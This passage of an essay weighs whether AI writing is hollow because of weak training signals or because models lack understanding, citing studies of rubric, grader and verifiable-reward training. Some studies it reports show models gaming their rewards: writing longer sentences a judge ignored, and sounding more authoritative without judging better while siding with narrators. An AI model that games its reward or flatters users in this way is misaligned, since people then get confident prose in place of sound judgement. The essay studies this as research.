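| Continue a story | The story so far | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Write a section of a Wikipedia article | The title and section heading | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The gain was largest for stories. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the trained model's continuation 19 times out of 20. They found that the original model followed an author's style poorly and often used weak similes, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". They acknowledge that 20 choices by the people who designed the method are only preliminary evidence.

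The Wikipedia task differed in that the model had to provide the content, and the gain was small. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak judge, but the model may also have lacked the knowledge. GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 on the Wikipedia task and 4.4 on stories, so the two tasks make different demands. A better training signal can't supply facts that a model never learned, and it may not be able to supply missing insights either.

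Training also had side effects that the judges' scores did not reflect. The average sentence in the model's stories grew from 13 words to 27, while the human average was 17. When the researchers added a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the judge apparently penalized neither length. On academic papers, the first round of training raised the score to 11.0 on the rubric it used, but lowered the score on a later rubric from 10.4 to 7.0. It took a second round of training to recover.

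The grader's effect is clearest in an experiment that changed the grader and kept the writer the same. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. Training directly on Opus's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100. When Qwen3-8B graded the stories instead, using the same instructions, Opus's scores rose by only about 3 points, 8% of that gain, before they began to fall.

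Replacing the weak grader showed that the model could write stories that Opus would rate far higher. Whether people would agree is unknown, because Opus both gave the rewards and measured the improvement. Ye and Benton also found that a small grader was much more reliable after learning from Opus's written reasons than from Opus's scores alone. This matters for preference training because developers usually don't record raters' reasons.

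### Better imitation or more depth?

A defender of the missing-understanding explanation can accept all these results and say that the models have become better at imitation. Novelists supplied the content that GPT-4o learned to phrase. Editors' corrections teach a model which expressions to avoid, but they can't give it a thought about its next subject. Li and colleagues planned to repeat their training until the rubrics could no longer distinguish the model's text from an expert's, so they were aiming for resemblance. Readers often recognize empty writing by its clichés. If training removes the clichés but leaves the writing empty, readers will like it more because its emptiness is harder to notice. On this view, readers' preferences become weaker evidence of depth as the imitation improves.

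The most direct support for this objection comes from moral argument. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A logic program confirmed that each dilemma forced a choice between two duties. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared every pair for quality of argument, and the training rewarded the answers that won. The model was a reasonable judge. When tested on pairs of ordinary arguments that people had rated, it couldn't decide on a third of them, but in the rest it chose the argument people preferred 78.5% of the time.

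The model's answers began to sound more authoritative. It used "must" and "should" far more often, replaced "because" with "thus", and made fewer concessions. Words of obligation were more strongly associated with reward than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. The model's verdicts on hard dilemmas also became more consistent. Reordering the options changed them 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%.

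The model's judgement didn't improve. When the researchers presented everyday conflicts from each side in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story 44.0% of the time, about as often as before (45.3%). It accepted the assumptions in users' questions slightly more often. It matched fables with their morals correctly 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%. Finding a fable's moral requires seeing the general point in a particular story, which is closer to depth than anything else these studies measured.

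This is good evidence that rewarding good argument can produce writing that only sounds well argued. It doesn't show that the model couldn't have judged better. With four carefully chosen examples in the prompt and no training, the original model sided with the narrator only 26.8% of the time, although it also accepted users' assumptions much more often. The model was also small and learned from its own judgements, and a better judge might have rewarded something other than "must".

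The imitation objection also doesn't refute all of the training-signal explanation. A new signal can stop text from seeming deep without giving it any content. If a model writes "Grief is sad" instead of "Grief is the silent architecture of becoming", its writing is no deeper, but it is no longer pseudo-profound. The editing and story experiments are fairly good evidence that training can reduce such ornate writing. Defenders of the training-signal explanation need evidence about content to explain why models don't replace it with insights.

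In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts preferred the research plans a model wrote after rubric training to those it wrote before in 70% of their judgements. The experts were probably responding at least partly to content, since the choice of experiment matters more in a plan than the prose does. But an expert may also prefer a plan because it is more complete, even if it doesn't contain a better idea.

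Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, questions whether style and content can be separated. He counted repeated phrases in a 2022 memoir by ChatGPT and in an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American classic. In Adams, the number of different four-word sequences was 98.9% of the total, so he almost never repeated one. In ChatGPT's memoir it was 75.6%. The memoir contains "as an AI" 110 times and "despite these challenges" 16 times. In two collections of eight million words, the figure was 88.7% for human text and 68.8% for AI text.

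Massaro reasons that a writer with fewer phrases can form fewer sentences, and so can express fewer ideas. As a simplification, he assumes that different sequences of words make different claims and identical sequences make the same one. The first half of that assumption is false, since people can say the same thing in many ways. A program that shuffles spiritual vocabulary can also produce endless new sequences without making any claim. Massaro's figure for Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, a deliberately repetitive work, is only 41.8%, but that doesn't mean Beckett had less to say than ChatGPT.

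A weaker version of the argument is convincing. A writer can use "Despite these challenges" to move on without saying what the challenges were. If an editor cuts the phrase, the writer has to name them or admit that there weren't any. Training that penalises stock phrases may therefore sometimes force a model to be specific, and a specific sentence is easier to question. But a model can also replace one empty phrase with a fresher one, so better style doesn't necessarily mean more content.

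An insight should survive paraphrase, so style and content can be separated well enough to test whether retraining improved a model's ideas or only its prose. Researchers could collect essays the model wrote before and after retraining and have people restate each essay's main claim in one plain sentence. Other readers, who hadn't seen the essays, would then judge which sentences told them more. If they preferred the claims from the retrained model, better phrasing couldn't be the reason. If they saw no difference, the training had probably improved only the prose. Paraphrasing loses much less from essays than from poems, whose meaning can depend on their exact words.

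### Work that can be checked

The best evidence for the training-signal explanation seems to come from mathematics. Ye and Benton write that training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, has substantially improved models in mathematical reasoning, logic and programming. They contrast this with "fuzzy" work such as moral philosophy, which is harder to check. Li and colleagues go further and say that models now perform at a superhuman level on a range of checkable tasks but remain relatively weak at others. If the same models do well wherever training can detect success, the quality of the signal is an obvious explanation for the difference.

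A programming experiment in the same paper shows that training with an unreliable judge can make a model worse at some problems. Li and colleagues created practice tasks for Qwen3.5-4B and used tests to check its programs and those of a stronger model. They kept only the tasks that Qwen3.5-4B usually failed and the stronger model usually solved. After training, Qwen3.5-4B solved 42.8% of a set of competition problems, up from 36.8%. When an AI judge replaced the tests, the trained model solved only 28.0%, fewer than before training, though it still improved on problems that a simulated user explained over several messages.

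The same experiment shows that a good signal is not always enough. The competition included 64 hard problems, and the model solved none of them before or after training, although a program checked every answer. Reinforcement learning usually needs some successes to build on. If a model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts on average, and training samples eight attempts at a time, the chance that a group contains a solution is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. If the model never finds one, checking its answers can't help. Likewise, a perfect detector of insight wouldn't help train a model that never wrote anything insightful.

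A correct mathematical result isn't necessarily deep, either. A proof checker will accept a valid proof whether it shows that 1,000,003 is odd or establishes a theorem that mathematicians have sought for a century. A program that checks only the final answer may accept a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. Even with a formal proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. None of these checks measures whether a result is interesting or whether a proof explains anything.

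Still, training on a sufficiently hard mathematics problem can reward insight indirectly. If no known method solves the problem, a model has to find a new one to get the right answer, and a program can confirm that answer without assessing the idea behind it. Writing about grief doesn't pose this kind of problem. A commonplace can be true, so even a perfect check on truth would reward "grief is sad" as much as an insight. In this sense, the training-signal side is right that mathematics has a kind of signal that essays lack.

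Those who blame missing understanding can reply that proving theorems doesn't require understanding human life. Everything a proof depends on can be written down as definitions and axioms, so someone who had never lost anybody could follow it. A remark about grief is profound because it fits an experience that it only partly describes. A model could become better at mathematics than any person and still be unable to tell which remarks fit.

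This reply is sound but limited, and it points to a weakness in the comparison. Mathematics differs from writing about grief in its subject and in whether anyone can check the work, so the contrast alone can't show which difference matters. Researchers would need tasks that vary subject and checkability separately.

| | Someone can check the answer | Nobody can easily check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | Prove a theorem | Explain why the theorem matters |
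| **Human life** | Predict what a bereaved person said she missed most | Write an essay on grief |

If the cause is an unrefined training signal, models should write hollow explanations of why theorems matter, even when they can prove the theorems. They should also predict well what bereaved people said, once they have trained on enough real answers. If the cause is that models don't understand human life, their explanations should be good and their predictions poor.

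The existing evidence covers only parts of this table. Writing computer science papers requires little understanding of grief or love, yet Qwen3.5-27B filled its sections with unnecessary detail until training with a rubric based on expert writing made it selective. A model can therefore write badly about a technical subject for reasons unrelated to human experience, although too much detail is a different fault from hollowness. Matching fables with their morals is the closest thing to a checkable task about human life. Gemma-4 4B matched barely more than half of the fables correctly, but its training rewarded arguments about other dilemmas, not correct morals. Training a model on the morals themselves and then reading its essays would better test whether a checkable signal about human life can make writing deeper.
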